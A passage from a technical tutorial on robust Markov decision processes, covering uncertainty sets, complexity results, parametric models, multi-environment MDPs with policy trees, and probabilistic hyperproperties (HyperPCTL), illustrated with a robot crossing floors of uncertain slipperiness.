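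For example, suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors. The left door is open with probability q and the right door with probability 1 − q, where q is between 0.1 and 0.9. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not (s, a)-rectangular, because one number governs both actions. If the robot always goes left, the worst case is q = 0.1, and it gets through with probability 0.1. If it tosses a fair coin, it gets through with probability 0.5 whatever q is. Randomising helps here, which it never does in an ordinary MDP with a reachability specification.

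The coin helps only if nature has to fix q before it sees which door the robot takes. If nature moved second, it would make the chosen door the bad one every time. Ou and Bi distinguish a nature that commits from one that reacts, and note that commitment generally gives less pessimistic results. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, the worst-case expected reward is 75 if nature commits and 55 if it reacts.

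If the same unknown number affects several states, the set is not rectangular at all. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives an example in which even memory becomes useful. An agent chooses between two actions and returns to the start every second step. One action always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which is which.

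The best memoryless policy tosses a coin each time, while a policy with memory can toss a coin once and then repeat the action if it led to the good state, or switch if it did not. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each further step multiplies a reward by 0.9, memory raises the worst-case return from about 2.37 to about 4.29. Memory has no such advantage when the set is (s, a)-rectangular, because nothing the agent observes in one state narrows down the possible transition probabilities in another.

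### Static and dynamic uncertainty

Intervals don't specify whether the unknown probability stays the same throughout a run. Under *static* uncertainty, nature chooses the distribution for each state and action once and uses it on every visit. Under *dynamic* uncertainty, nature may choose a new one on each visit. For example, uncertainty about a floor's crash probability is static if the probability is constant, and dynamic if it drifts between 0.012 and 0.031 with the humidity.

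The two semantics give the same answer for the robot. Each time it goes slow, the worst choice of probabilities is the one that makes a crash most likely, so allowing the choice to change from one time to the next makes no difference. Volk and colleagues state that the two semantics coincide in interval MDPs for reachability without a deadline and for expected rewards. This makes the robust value useful even if nobody knows whether the probabilities are constant.

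The equivalence depends on rectangularity and on what the agent can observe. In Grand-Clément's example, the agent can learn which action is good only because the good action stays the same. If nature could swap the two actions at every visit, the first observation would not help the agent choose later. Suilen and colleagues report that the two semantics can also differ when the agent only partially observes the state, even for (s, a)-rectangular sets.

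### What rectangularity does to complexity

Most complexity results concern the expected discounted reward rather than the probability that a temporal formula holds. The following table combines results for static uncertainty from an overview by Suilen and colleagues with newer results from Pérez (2026), *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*. All the sets in the table are convex, so any mixture of two allowed transition functions is also allowed.

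| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Worst case of a given policy | Does some policy guarantee a given value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | Memoryless, deterministic | Polynomial time | In NP |
| s-rectangular | Memoryless, randomised | Polynomial time | In PSPACE |
| Neither | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. Even evaluating a given policy can be NP-hard when the set of possible transition probabilities is rectangular but not convex. A finite list of possible environments is neither convex nor rectangular.

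The entries for NP and PSPACE come from Pérez and hold for sets described by linear inequalities. Earlier work only approximated the optimum or covered special cases, such as sets given by a list of their corners. Such a list can be exponentially longer than the inequalities.

The proof for the (s, a)-rectangular case starts with a fixed policy. Its worst-case value is the largest x that does not exceed the average under any allowed distribution. For always slow, with p between 0.012 and 0.031 and the goal probability fixed at 0.5, this means the largest x with

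x ≤ 0.5 + (0.5 − p)x for every p in the interval.

There are infinitely many of these inequalities, but each is linear in x. Linear programming duality, a standard technique, replaces them with a small finite set. Here the result is x = 0.942, from the inequality for p = 0.031. A deterministic memoryless policy has a short description and can be checked in polynomial time, so the threshold question is in NP.

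Pérez also shows that the threshold question is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, a two-player game on a graph. No polynomial-time algorithm for parity games is known, so a polynomial-time exact algorithm for robust MDPs would settle a long-standing open problem. Robust policy iteration does run in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. But the bound on its number of rounds grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so it does not cover the robot's specification, which has no discounting.

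Grand-Clément's notes contain a proof that evaluating a single policy is hard without rectangularity. The proof is a reduction from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The towns become the states of a Markov chain whose probabilities nature chooses, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the home town. The probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1, just like those of leaving it, and this constraint ties all the states together. Nature can then achieve the lowest conceivable reward only by sending the agent through all the other towns before it returns home, which is possible if and only if the round trip exists.

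### Parametric models

In a *parametric model*, the transition probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters. For example, the robot crashes with probability p and stays in s0 with probability 0.5 − p. The same parameter may appear in several states, so a parametric model can express the dependencies that a rectangular set cannot.

For a fixed policy, one can solve the equations of the Markov chain with the parameters left as symbols. The result is the *solution function*, which gives the probability of satisfying the specification for every value of the parameters. In general it is a ratio of two polynomials, and for the always-slow policy it is 1 / (1 + 2p).

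Because this function can become enormous, Storm also has ways to avoid computing it. One is to look for *monotonicity*. If the probability of success never rises when a parameter rises, the worst case over an interval lies at its upper end, and a single check there covers the whole interval. The function 1 / (1 + 2p) falls as p rises, so checking always slow at p = 0.031 is enough.

Not every model is monotone. Suppose another robot crosses the room in two moves. On each move it pulls to the left with probability q and to the right with probability 1 − q, by the same distance. It ends up at its charger if the two pulls cancel out, which happens with probability

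q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Suppose q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot reaches the charger with probability 0.48 at both ends of the interval and 0.5 in the middle. If a pit replaced the charger, and the requirement were that the robot fall into it with probability at most 0.49, checks at both ends would pass even though the requirement fails at q = 0.5.

This robot also shows what one loses by treating a shared parameter as several independent intervals. The parameter q appears in three states: at the start, after a pull to the left and after a pull to the right. In an interval MDP, nature can choose a different q in each state. In the worst case, it picks q = 0.6 after a pull to the left, so the robot pulls right with probability only 0.4, and it picks q = 0.4 after a pull to the right. The robot then reaches its charger with probability 0.40. The opposite choices give the best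 case, a probability of 0.60.

| Model | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| One shared parameter q | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| An independent interval in each state | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The range is ten times as wide, although most of the values in it do not occur under any single value of q. The robot meets a requirement of 0.42 for every q, but the interval MDP cannot show this.

*Region verification* checks a whole range of parameter values by starting from this crude bound and improving it. A method called parameter lifting first treats the occurrences of each parameter as independent and computes the worst case. If that meets the requirement, so does every value in the range. If it does not, the method splits the range and tries again. The independent worst case is 0.44 both for q between 0.4 and 0.5 and for q between 0.5 and 0.6, because the values nature picks for different occurrences of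 q can now differ less. Both halves meet the requirement of 0.42, so two further checks prove it for every q between 0.4 and 0.6.

Treating the parameter as independent in each state sometimes gives the same worst case as using one shared value. If the always-slow robot crosses ten rooms with the same floor, one p appears in ten states, and the highest p is the worst choice in all of them, whether p is chosen once or separately for each room.

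Solving a robust MDP means finding one policy that works for all parameter values. Questions about parametric MDPs often swap the roles of policies and parameters. In *parameter synthesis*, as Suilen and colleagues describe it, the goal is to find parameter values under which every policy meets the specification. This applies, for example, when an engineer can still adjust the machine. With only memoryless deterministic policies, the problem is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters. For an arbitrary number, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

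### A slightly loaded die

In the Orchard game, the best winning probability is 0.6314 with a fair die. If the probability of each face can be off by up to 1/36, the best winning probability ranges from 0.4315, the robust value, to 0.7961.

The six lower bounds of 5/36 add up to 30/36, and each face can take at most 2/36 of the remaining 6/36. To produce the worst die, the greedy procedure therefore raises exactly three faces to 7/36 and leaves the other three at 5/36. One of the raised faces is always the raven, because rolling it moves the raven closer to the orchard. The other two depend on the state of the game. For example, once the apple tree is empty, rolling an apple wastes the round, so nature makes apples more likely.

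A real loaded die has the same bias throughout the game, but the interval MDP allows a different bias in each of the 3,120 states in which the players throw it, with one state for each combination of remaining fruit and raven position. The values 0.4315 and 0.7961 are therefore lower and upper bounds for a die with an unknown but constant bias. The equivalence of static and dynamic uncertainty does not tighten these bounds, because static uncertainty fixes the distribution only within each state.

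### Learning intervals from data

Intervals often come from observations. The usual procedure, which Suilen and colleagues outline, counts how often each action led to each next state and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. If N observations of an action give a frequency p̂ for some next state, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

which misses the true probability with a chance of at most δ.

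The guarantee has to cover all the intervals together, so one divides δ by the number of uncertain transitions, as with many sampled policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP then lies in the learned interval MDP, and the robust value is a valid lower bound for the real system. Such guarantees are called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The probability is over the data collected, so a few possible data sets would be misleading and give a bound that is too high.

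The choice of formula makes a large difference. For 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.05, the upper end of Hoeffding's interval is 0.063, twice that of the sharper interval, 0.012 to 0.031. The width of Hoeffding's interval doesn't reflect that frequencies near 0 vary less than those near 0.5. With an upper end of 0.063, always going slow guarantees only 0.888, which is worse than going fast. If the share of crashes stayed the same, the engineers would need about 46,000 attempts to show that p is below 0.0263 with Hoeffding's formula, whereas 3,000 are enough with the sharper interval.

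These intervals reflect a lack of knowledge, or *epistemic* uncertainty, so more data shrink them. The chance that a single slow attempt crashes is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains even if one knows p exactly. Suilen and colleagues warn that not every uncertainty set is epistemic. For example, if humidity changes p from hour to hour, longer testing will not narrow the range.

### The jump at probability zero

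Another problem with Hoeffding's interval for the crash probability is that it starts at 0. For some questions, it matters greatly whether a probability is zero or tiny.

Suppose a robot parks on a slope. At each step it slides off and crashes with probability p, and otherwise it stays put. The probability that it crashes within k steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it ever crashes is 0 when p = 0 but jumps to 1 for any positive p, however small.

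No number of crash-free steps can establish whether p is exactly zero. After a million steps without a crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is at most about 3 in a million. This still allows both p = 0 and p > 0, so the probability of an eventual crash may be 0 or 1. A deadline removes this problem, because if p is at most 3 in a million, the robot crashes within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.003.

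The always-slow robot does not have this problem even without a deadline, because 1 / (1 + 2p) approaches 1 smoothly as p approaches 0. It leaves s0 with probability at least 0.5 in every step, so it usually spends too few steps there for a tiny p to have much effect. The jump can occur only if the system at p = 0 has an end component, a set of states in which it can stay forever.

The standard definition of interval MDPs avoids the jump by allowing a transition's lower bound to be 0 only if its upper bound is also 0. All members of the uncertainty set then have the same transitions, so the graph analysis that precedes value iteration gives the same result for each of them. But when the data leave open whether a transition exists, the modeller has to decide whether to include it. For the robot on the slope, that decision rather than the data determines the eventual crash probability, which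 is 0 if the crash transition is deleted and 1 if it is kept with any positive lower bound.

Suilen and colleagues point to statistical model checking for ways around this requirement. One is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability, such as 0.001. About 3,000 steps without a crash then rule out the crash transition with 95 per cent confidence. This works only if there is evidence from outside the data for the minimum. Under one common definition of efficient learning, objectives without a finite horizon are not learnable, and methods for them offer only best-effort guarantees that improve with more data.

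### Are robust values too pessimistic?

Critics have long said that robust MDPs are too pessimistic. Suppose a robot crosses ten rooms with different floors, always going slow, and engineers saw 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts on each floor. The nominal probability of success is 0.9615¹⁰ ≈ 0.676. The robust calculation sets the crash probability p to 0.031 in every room and gives 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55. For this value to be correct, all ten separate test series would have to underestimate p by the same amount. If their errors are treated as independent, a 95 per cent interval for the probability of completing the whole trip goes down only to about 0.64.

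If the ten rooms have the same floor and the engineers tested it once, 0.55 is right, because one unlucky test series would affect the estimate for every room. The robust value's pessimism therefore depends on whether the uncertainties have a common cause. A common cause can also make the robust value far too low, as with the robot that pulls left and right.

One reply is to use less rectangular sets, as Ou and Bi recommend, but this quickly runs into hard problems. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-type equation works in general. Some other sets work if the reward does not depend on the next state, including *r-rectangular* sets, in which every distribution is a fixed mixture of a few unknown factors, such as the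 condition of the wheels and that of the floor.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, for any given memoryless policy, an r-rectangular set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Researchers had hoped that r-rectangular sets would give less pessimistic results, since the same factors affect many states. But the worst version of each factor is the same in every state, so choosing it separately for each state would not make the worst case any worse, just as with the ten rooms that share a floor. Where the worst value differs between states, as in the example with q, a less pessimistic result requires giving up the efficient algorithm.

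A second approach uses information about which parameter values are likely. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather. Past weather records provide a distribution over the parameters, so the drone's operators can seek a guarantee that holds on 99 per cent of days instead of one that covers the worst possible day. If they check 300 randomly drawn days and the drone meets its requirement on all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it does so on at least 99 per cent of days.

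The Bayesian approach applies the same idea to ignorance about a single environment. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the tests, after 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts there is a probability of about 88 per cent that p is below 0.0263. The robot's owner may find this more informative than a worst case of 0.942. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, build such beliefs into the search for a policy. Their agent updates its belief about the transition probabilities after every step and seeks the policy with the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula, averaged over that belief. Solving this problem exactly is usually infeasible, so they approximate the solution by simulating possible futures.

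An average over beliefs loses the guarantee, as does the average over buildings with dry and slippery floors, and it also depends on the initial belief. For a safety requirement, the pessimistic value is often the one that matters, but computing the optimistic value too shows how much the uncertainty contributes. If both are above the threshold, the requirement holds despite the uncertainty, and if both are below it, collecting more data will not make the robot meet the requirement. For always slow, the pessimistic value is 0.942 and the optimistic value is about 0.977 when only p is uncertain. The threshold of 0.95 lies between them, so the sensible next step is to test more slow attempts.

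## One policy for many environments

An interval suits a crash probability that could lie anywhere between 0.012 and 0.031. A *family of MDPs* describes uncertainty between a few distinct situations, such as whether the floor is dry or wet, or which corner a chair stands in. It is a finite set of MDPs with the same states, initial state and actions in each state, but different transition probabilities. Any policy for one member can therefore run in all of them.

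The order of the quantifiers matters here too. Under ∀δ ∃σ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95, the policy can differ from member to member, while ∃σ ∀δ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 requires a *robust policy*, a single policy that meets the specification in every member.

A robust policy works for every member of the family, but a family may have no robust policy even when each member has a suitable policy of its own.

### A dry floor and a wet floor

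Suppose the robot has to work on two floors. On the dry floor the original probabilities hold. On the wet floor going slow is the riskier choice, because the robot drifts sideways as it creeps along:

| Floor | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | goal 0.9, crash 0.1 | goal 0.5, crash 0.02, stay in s0 0.48 |
| Wet | goal 0.97, crash 0.03 | goal 0.5, crash 0.08, stay in s0 0.42 |

The always-slow policy succeeds with probability 0.9615 on the dry floor but 0.5 / 0.58 ≈ 0.862 on the wet one. The always-fast policy succeeds with probability 0.9 on the dry floor and 0.97 on the wet one. With a threshold of 0.95, each floor has a policy that passes, but neither of these two passes on both.

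Memory and randomisation help a little. While the robot is in s0, its history is just the number of slow attempts so far, so every deterministic policy has the form "go slow k times, then fast", with "always go slow" as the limiting case. A randomised policy is equivalent to drawing k at random.

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.900 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| Always slow | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
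| Slow once, then fast | 0.932 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| In s0, go fast with probability 0.442 each time | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Choose always fast with probability 0.587 at the start, otherwise always slow | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

No policy reaches 0.95 on both floors. Suppose a fair coin decides which floor the robot gets. Always going fast then succeeds with probability (0.9 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.935. Going slow once and then fast (k = 1) averages 0.920, and every larger k gives less. Drawing k at random cannot beat the best k, so no policy averages more than 0.935, but a policy that reached 0.95 on both floors would average at least 0.95.

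A fair coin is enough for this proof, but a different coin gives a tighter bound. Bordais and Raskin prove that this method always finds the exact limit, because the best guarantee over all environments equals the best average under the least favourable prior, where a prior assigns a probability to each environment. For the robot, the least favourable prior makes the floor dry with probability 0.637. The always-fast and always-slow policies then both average 0.925, and no policy does better, so the policy in the last row of the table is optimal.

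### Learning which environment it is

Memory helps so little here because the robot learns almost nothing about the floor by the time it matters. A slow attempt is slightly more likely to be undecided on the dry floor (0.48 against 0.42). If the robot starts with even odds, five undecided attempts in a row raise the probability of a dry floor to 0.66, but at most 2.5 per cent of runs get that far.

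This changes if the robot can test the floor safely. Suppose it can spin a wheel on the spot and then return to s0, and the wheel slips with probability 0.1 on the dry floor and 0.3 on the wet one. The robot can repeat this test, guess the floor from the share of slips, and go slow or fast accordingly. It meets the threshold on both floors as long as each kind of wrong guess has a probability of at most 0.18.

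Raskin and Sankur give a general bound for this. If an outcome has probabilities d₁ and d₂ in the two environments, then

K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²

tests keep the probability of a wrong guess below ε. For the robot this comes to 86 tests. The bound is generous, and an exact calculation shows that 14 tests are enough if the robot takes three or more slips to mean a wet floor. A family without a robust policy has acquired one because the robot has an extra action, although the action does nothing to bring it closer to the goal.

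With more tests, the probabilities of success approach the best possible ones, 0.9615 and 0.97, but never reach both, because a misleading series of slips is always possible. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, contrast this kind of learning with one that leaves no doubt. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52. Before naming the missing card, a player may look at a random card, put it back and shuffle, as often as the player likes. A player who continues until 51 different cards have turned up, which happens with probability 1, cannot be wrong. The robot's slip test is more like guessing which of two card types appears twice, where some doubt always remains.

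Learning from frequencies can require unlimited memory. Raskin and Sankur describe a system in which sampling ends at a random time and the policy must then commit to a guess about which environment it is in. The best policy picks the environment that makes the observed outcomes more likely. This requires an exact tally of the outcomes, and no finite memory can hold every possible tally because the sampling may last arbitrarily long. A policy with finite memory can still get as close to the optimum as desired.

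### How much harder a robust policy is

Finding a policy for each member takes polynomial time if the members are given as a list, since one can solve them one at a time. Memoryless policies are enough because the dynamics of each member are known.

Deciding whether one memoryless deterministic policy works in every member of a family of MDPs is NP-complete, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note. A candidate policy is easy to check by evaluating it in each member, but finding one is hard. In a single MDP, the Bellman equations determine the best action in each state from the values of the next states. In a family, each state has one value per member, and an action that raises the value in one member may lower it in another. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the actions chosen in all the other states.

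Randomised policies can also require irrational probabilities. The 0.442 in the robot's table is a rounded solution of a quadratic equation, and the exact value is irrational, so we cannot write the best memoryless policy as a list of fractions. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is typical. It considers the expected reward over a fixed number of steps, with randomised policies that may depend on the current state and the time. Deciding whether one such policy guarantees a given reward in all members is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

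The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the policy has full memory. The right action may then depend on everything the policy has observed about its environment, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

| What one looks for | Policies allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for each member | Any | Polynomial time |
| A robust policy for a reachability threshold | Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
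| A robust policy for a reward over a fixed number of steps | Dependent on state and time, randomised | As hard as solving polynomial inequalities over the reals |
| A robust policy for a reward over a fixed number of steps | History-dependent, randomised | PSPACE-complete |
| A robust policy that succeeds with probability 1 | History-dependent | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time for a fixed number of members |

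Researchers who study robust policies with memory call a family a *multi-environment MDP*. It resembles a partially observable MDP whose hidden part is the environment. The resemblance is exact if the environment is drawn from a known prior, but not if the policy has to work in the worst environment. Chatterjee and colleagues correct earlier papers that treated the two models as one. They argue that deterministic policies are always sufficient in a partially observable MDP, whereas a robust policy may need to randomise. For example, the robot's best deterministic policy guarantees 0.907, and its best randomised policy guarantees 0.925.

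Multi-environment MDPs are also far more tractable than partially observable MDPs, for which no algorithm can decide whether the probability of success can be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs. Bordais and Raskin explain that the difference arises because the hidden environment never changes, so the agent's uncertainty about it can only shrink on average.

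For thresholds below 1, the known algorithms solve an approximate version called the *gap problem*. They must return yes if some policy guarantees the threshold and no if every policy falls short by more than a chosen margin. In between, they may return either answer. Raskin and Sankur proved this problem NP-hard even for two environments and models without loops. The first general algorithm needed doubly exponential space. Bordais and Raskin's algorithm computes the best average for many priors over the environments and takes the lowest. It needs exponential space, or polynomial space if the probabilities are not written too compactly.

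An agent that does not know its environment may also be unable to see the whole state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, mention experts who disagree about how to model a problem, and look for one policy that works whichever expert is right. For rewards over a fixed number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single partially observable MDP. Having several environments therefore makes an ordinary MDP much harder to solve but leaves a partially observable one in the same complexity class.

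### The quotient MDP and the game

Even the question that can be answered in polynomial time is difficult in practice when a family has millions of members. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore look for robust policies that work for large parts of a family at once. They consider only memoryless deterministic policies and use two approximations that treat many members as a single model.

The first approximation is the quotient MDP, whose maximum for the dry and wet floors is 0.97. As with the slippery floor, only a maximum below the threshold is conclusive, because the policy that attains it may combine actions from different members. In a small example with two members, Andriushchenko and colleagues obtain a maximum of 0.8. This shows that neither member has a policy that meets a threshold of 0.9, but it is inconclusive for a threshold of 0.5, even though both members have a policy that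 meets it.

The second approximation gives the two kinds of choice to two opponents. In the resulting *stochastic game*, Player 1 picks an action and wants to reach the target. Player 2 then picks the member whose probabilities apply to that action, and wants to prevent it. For the robot, the value of the game is the solution of

x = max( min(0.9, 0.97), min(0.5 + 0.48x, 0.5 + 0.42x) ),

where the first minimum belongs to fast and the second to slow. The solution is x = 0.9, with Player 1 always going fast. This is the robust Bellman equation with two possible distributions for each action in place of an interval.

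The value of the game is a sound lower bound. A real environment corresponds to a Player 2 who always picks the same member, while Player 1's policy guarantees the value even against a Player 2 who can switch between members. If the value meets the threshold, the policy is therefore robust. In the two-member example, the game has value 0.6, which proves that one policy exceeds 0.5 in both members.

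If the value is below the threshold, a robust policy may still exist, because Player 2, unlike a fixed environment, can switch members during a run and wait to see which action Player 1 takes.

The order of moves in the game matches the order of the quantifiers. If Player 2 picked the floor before the robot picked its speed, the robot could respond to each floor, and the value would be 0.9615. That would prove that each floor has a suitable policy, but it would not provide a robust one. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the other order mainly because it keeps the game smaller. For each state of the model, letting Player 2 move first can require an extra state per member, while letting Player 1 move first requires only one per action.

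### Policy trees

The two approximations leave a gap between them, and the algorithm closes it by splitting the family:

1. Solve the game. If its value meets the threshold, record Player 1's policy for the whole family and stop.
2. Otherwise, compute the maximum of the quotient MDP. If it is below the threshold, record that no member has a suitable policy and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the family into two parts and repeat the procedure for each.

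The result is a *policy tree*. Each leaf covers part of the family and holds either a robust policy for that part or a record that none of its members has a suitable policy. The procedure always ends because both approximations are exact for a single member.

For the two floors and a threshold of 0.95, the game's value of 0.9 is below the threshold and the quotient's value of 0.97 is above it, so the algorithm separates the floors. It records "always slow" for the dry floor and "always fast" for the wet one. The tree would be a single leaf with a threshold of 0.9, because "always fast" is good enough on both floors, and also with a threshold of 0.98, because neither floor has a suitable policy.

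The choice of split matters in larger families. By default, the algorithm puts members that Player 2 uses in different places into different parts. Against the robot, Player 2 answers "fast" with the dry floor and "slow" with the wet one, so the two floors go into different parts. Player 1 never chooses "slow" in this game, so the algorithm has to consider Player 2's answers even to moves that Player 1 doesn't make.

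A final step merges compatible policies. Two policies are compatible if they choose the same actions in all states that both can reach, and a single policy can then replace them. The algorithm also tests whether the policy of one leaf works for its neighbour.

### Results on large families

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15 families and compared it with solving the members one by one. They extrapolated the time for one-by-one solving when it exceeded two hours. Some of the results:

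| Family | Members | Members with a suitable policy | Policies in the tree | Time | Speed relative to one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodge-3 | 94 million | 100% | 246 | 1,453 s | over 1,000 times |
| obs-10-9 | 400 million | 100% | 2,672 | 275 s | over 1,000 times |
| rov-100 | 20 million | 46.9% | 69 | 728 s | 52 times |
| uav-roz | 4,000 | 98.9% | 1 | 36 s | 2.7 times |
| virus | 70,000 | 83.3% | 515 | 413 s | 0.7 times |
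| rocks-6-4 | 6,561 | 100% | 2,238 | 108 s | 0.2 times |

One-by-one checking covered only 3.7 per cent of the family dodge-3 in a day. In less than half an hour, the algorithm found 246 policies that together cover all its members. A second alternative, which stores the whole family as one large MDP in compressed form, ran out of memory on 8 of the 15 families, including dodge-3.

Much of the compactness came from merging. It reduced the number of policies for rov-100 from about 38,000 to 69, and for uav-roz from 234 to 1, so a single policy works for every member of uav-roz for which any policy works. The game had not found this policy for the whole family.

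The method suits families whose members are similar and whose threshold leaves some slack, because a good policy for one member is then good enough for its neighbours. Using the tree also requires the system to identify which member it faces at run time, so that it can select the right leaf.

The method does worst on rocks-6-4, where a robot must deliver coffee to four desks in an empty room and the members differ in where the desks are. A policy that visits every cell is robust for the whole family. Solving the game cannot produce this policy, because Player 2 can keep moving a desk out of the robot's way. The algorithm split the family into 6,561 separate members, which took five times as long as solving them one by one, and merging still left 2,238 policies when one would be enough. The virus family shows a similar weakness.

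Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a weaker Player 2 that chooses the member at random. Each step became faster, but the resulting policies were much less robust. The trees usually grew larger, and several of the biggest families exceeded the one-hour time limit.

### Searching for the robust policy directly

Another approach avoids the game by having a program propose policies and a model checker test them. Checking a given policy takes little computation, so this is feasible if each failure also rules out many other candidates. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, point out that checking remains easy for finite-memory policies even under partial observation, where finding a policy is undecidable.

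*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) combines Storm with Z3, a solver for logical formulas. Z3 fixes the policy's choices one at a time. After each choice, Storm computes the maximum over all the choices still open. If this maximum is below the threshold, no completion of the policy can succeed, so Z3 discards them all. Storm also identifies which fixed choices contributed to the failure, so Z3 can discard every policy that shares them. When a complete policy fails in some environment, Z3 rules it out and continues the search.

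This method found a robust policy for rocks-6-4, a five-node decision tree, and proved that no smaller tree works. In this model the robot slips to the left of its direction of travel 10 per cent of the time, and the policy uses these slips to move it through the room in a spiral until it has visited every cell.

It does not replace the earlier techniques, however. Heck and colleagues compared it with an extended version of PAYNT, which implements Andriushchenko and colleagues' algorithm, on 82 problems that require a robust policy. With a limit of 30 minutes, each tool solved 43 problems, including 16 that the other could not. Neither tool solved the remaining 23, even though both considered only policies with no memory or a small, fixed amount.

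## Specifications that compare several executions

Every specification so far puts a threshold on the probability of one event, such as reaching the goal without a crash. Other requirements compare probabilities with one another, without fixing how high any of them should be. For example, a delivery robot should serve two customers equally well wherever they live, someone who watches a program run should not be able to infer a password, and a new controller should crash no more often than the old one.

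Computing the maximum and minimum of each probability separately does not settle such questions. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and there are two chargers, A and B:

- In one building, the left corridor leads to A and the right corridor to B.
- In another building, the left corridor leads past both chargers and the right corridor past neither.

In both buildings, the probability of reaching A has a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0, as does the probability of reaching B. But the two probabilities are equal under every policy only in the second building. In the first, a robot that always turns left reaches A with probability 1 and B with probability 0.

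### Quantifiers over policies and states

One can check ¬crash U goal by looking at one execution at a time. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on a whole set of executions, and a *probabilistic* hyperproperty relates the probabilities of what happens in them. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced a logic for such requirements on Markov chains in *HyperPCTL* (2018). Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended it to MDPs. A HyperPCTL formula has three layers:

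1. Quantifiers over policies, ∀σ or ∃σ.
2. Quantifiers over starting states, ∀s(σ) or ∃s(σ). Each one starts a separate execution in state s under policy σ.
3. A formula that compares probabilities, which one may also add, subtract and multiply. An index shows which execution a proposition refers to, so goal_s means that the execution from s is at the goal.

For example, let h be a secret that is true in some starting states and false in others, and let l be something an observer can see. The requirement that l reveals nothing about h is

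∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ). (h_s ⊕ h_s′) → P(F l_s) = P(F l_s′),

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two holds. Ábrahám and colleagues give a small MDP with two actions, where the outcome of one action depends on the secret and the outcome of the other does not. The formula is false in this MDP, but it becomes true if ∃σ replaces ∀σ. If an attacker can influence the policy, ∀σ is the right choice.

The policy can also represent the secret. In another of their examples, a program encrypts a message with a key, and an attacker's program counts up until the encryption finishes. The model has one action for a key bit of 0 and one for a key bit of 1, so each policy corresponds to a key. The specification requires any two policies to give every final count the same probability.

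### Self-composition

If the policies are fixed, one can evaluate a HyperPCTL formula by running copies of the model side by side. This construction is called *self-composition*. With two copies, each state is a pair, and the transition probabilities multiply:

P((s₁, s₂), (s₁′, s₂′)) = P₁(s₁, s₁′) × P₂(s₂, s₂′).

Suppose two robots cross separate rooms and both always go slow. The probability that they arrive at the same step depends on both executions. At each step, both arrive with probability 0.5² = 0.25, and both remain undecided with probability 0.48² = 0.2304. The probability that they arrive together is therefore 0.25 / (1 − 0.2304) ≈ 0.325. Computing it this way requires a model whose states are pairs, so n states become n². The board game Orchard, with 22,469 states, would have about 505 million pairs.

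### Why model checking is undecidable

Finding the policies is harder than evaluating them. Ábrahám and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every HyperPCTL formula on every MDP. A PCTL threshold on reachability depends only on the maximum or minimum probability, which memoryless deterministic policies attain. A HyperPCTL formula can require a value in between. Suppose a robot that can wait or go through a door to its goal must arrive with probability exactly 0.5. If a memoryless policy goes through the door with any positive probability, the robot eventually arrives with probability 1, so the robot has to toss a coin once and remember the result.

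Intermediate values alone do not make the problem undecidable, since efficient algorithms exist for simple cases like this one. A further difficulty is that each policy observes only its own execution. If a single policy could observe all the copies, the self-composition would be an ordinary MDP. But a robot cannot observe the other copy, so its situation resembles partial observation.

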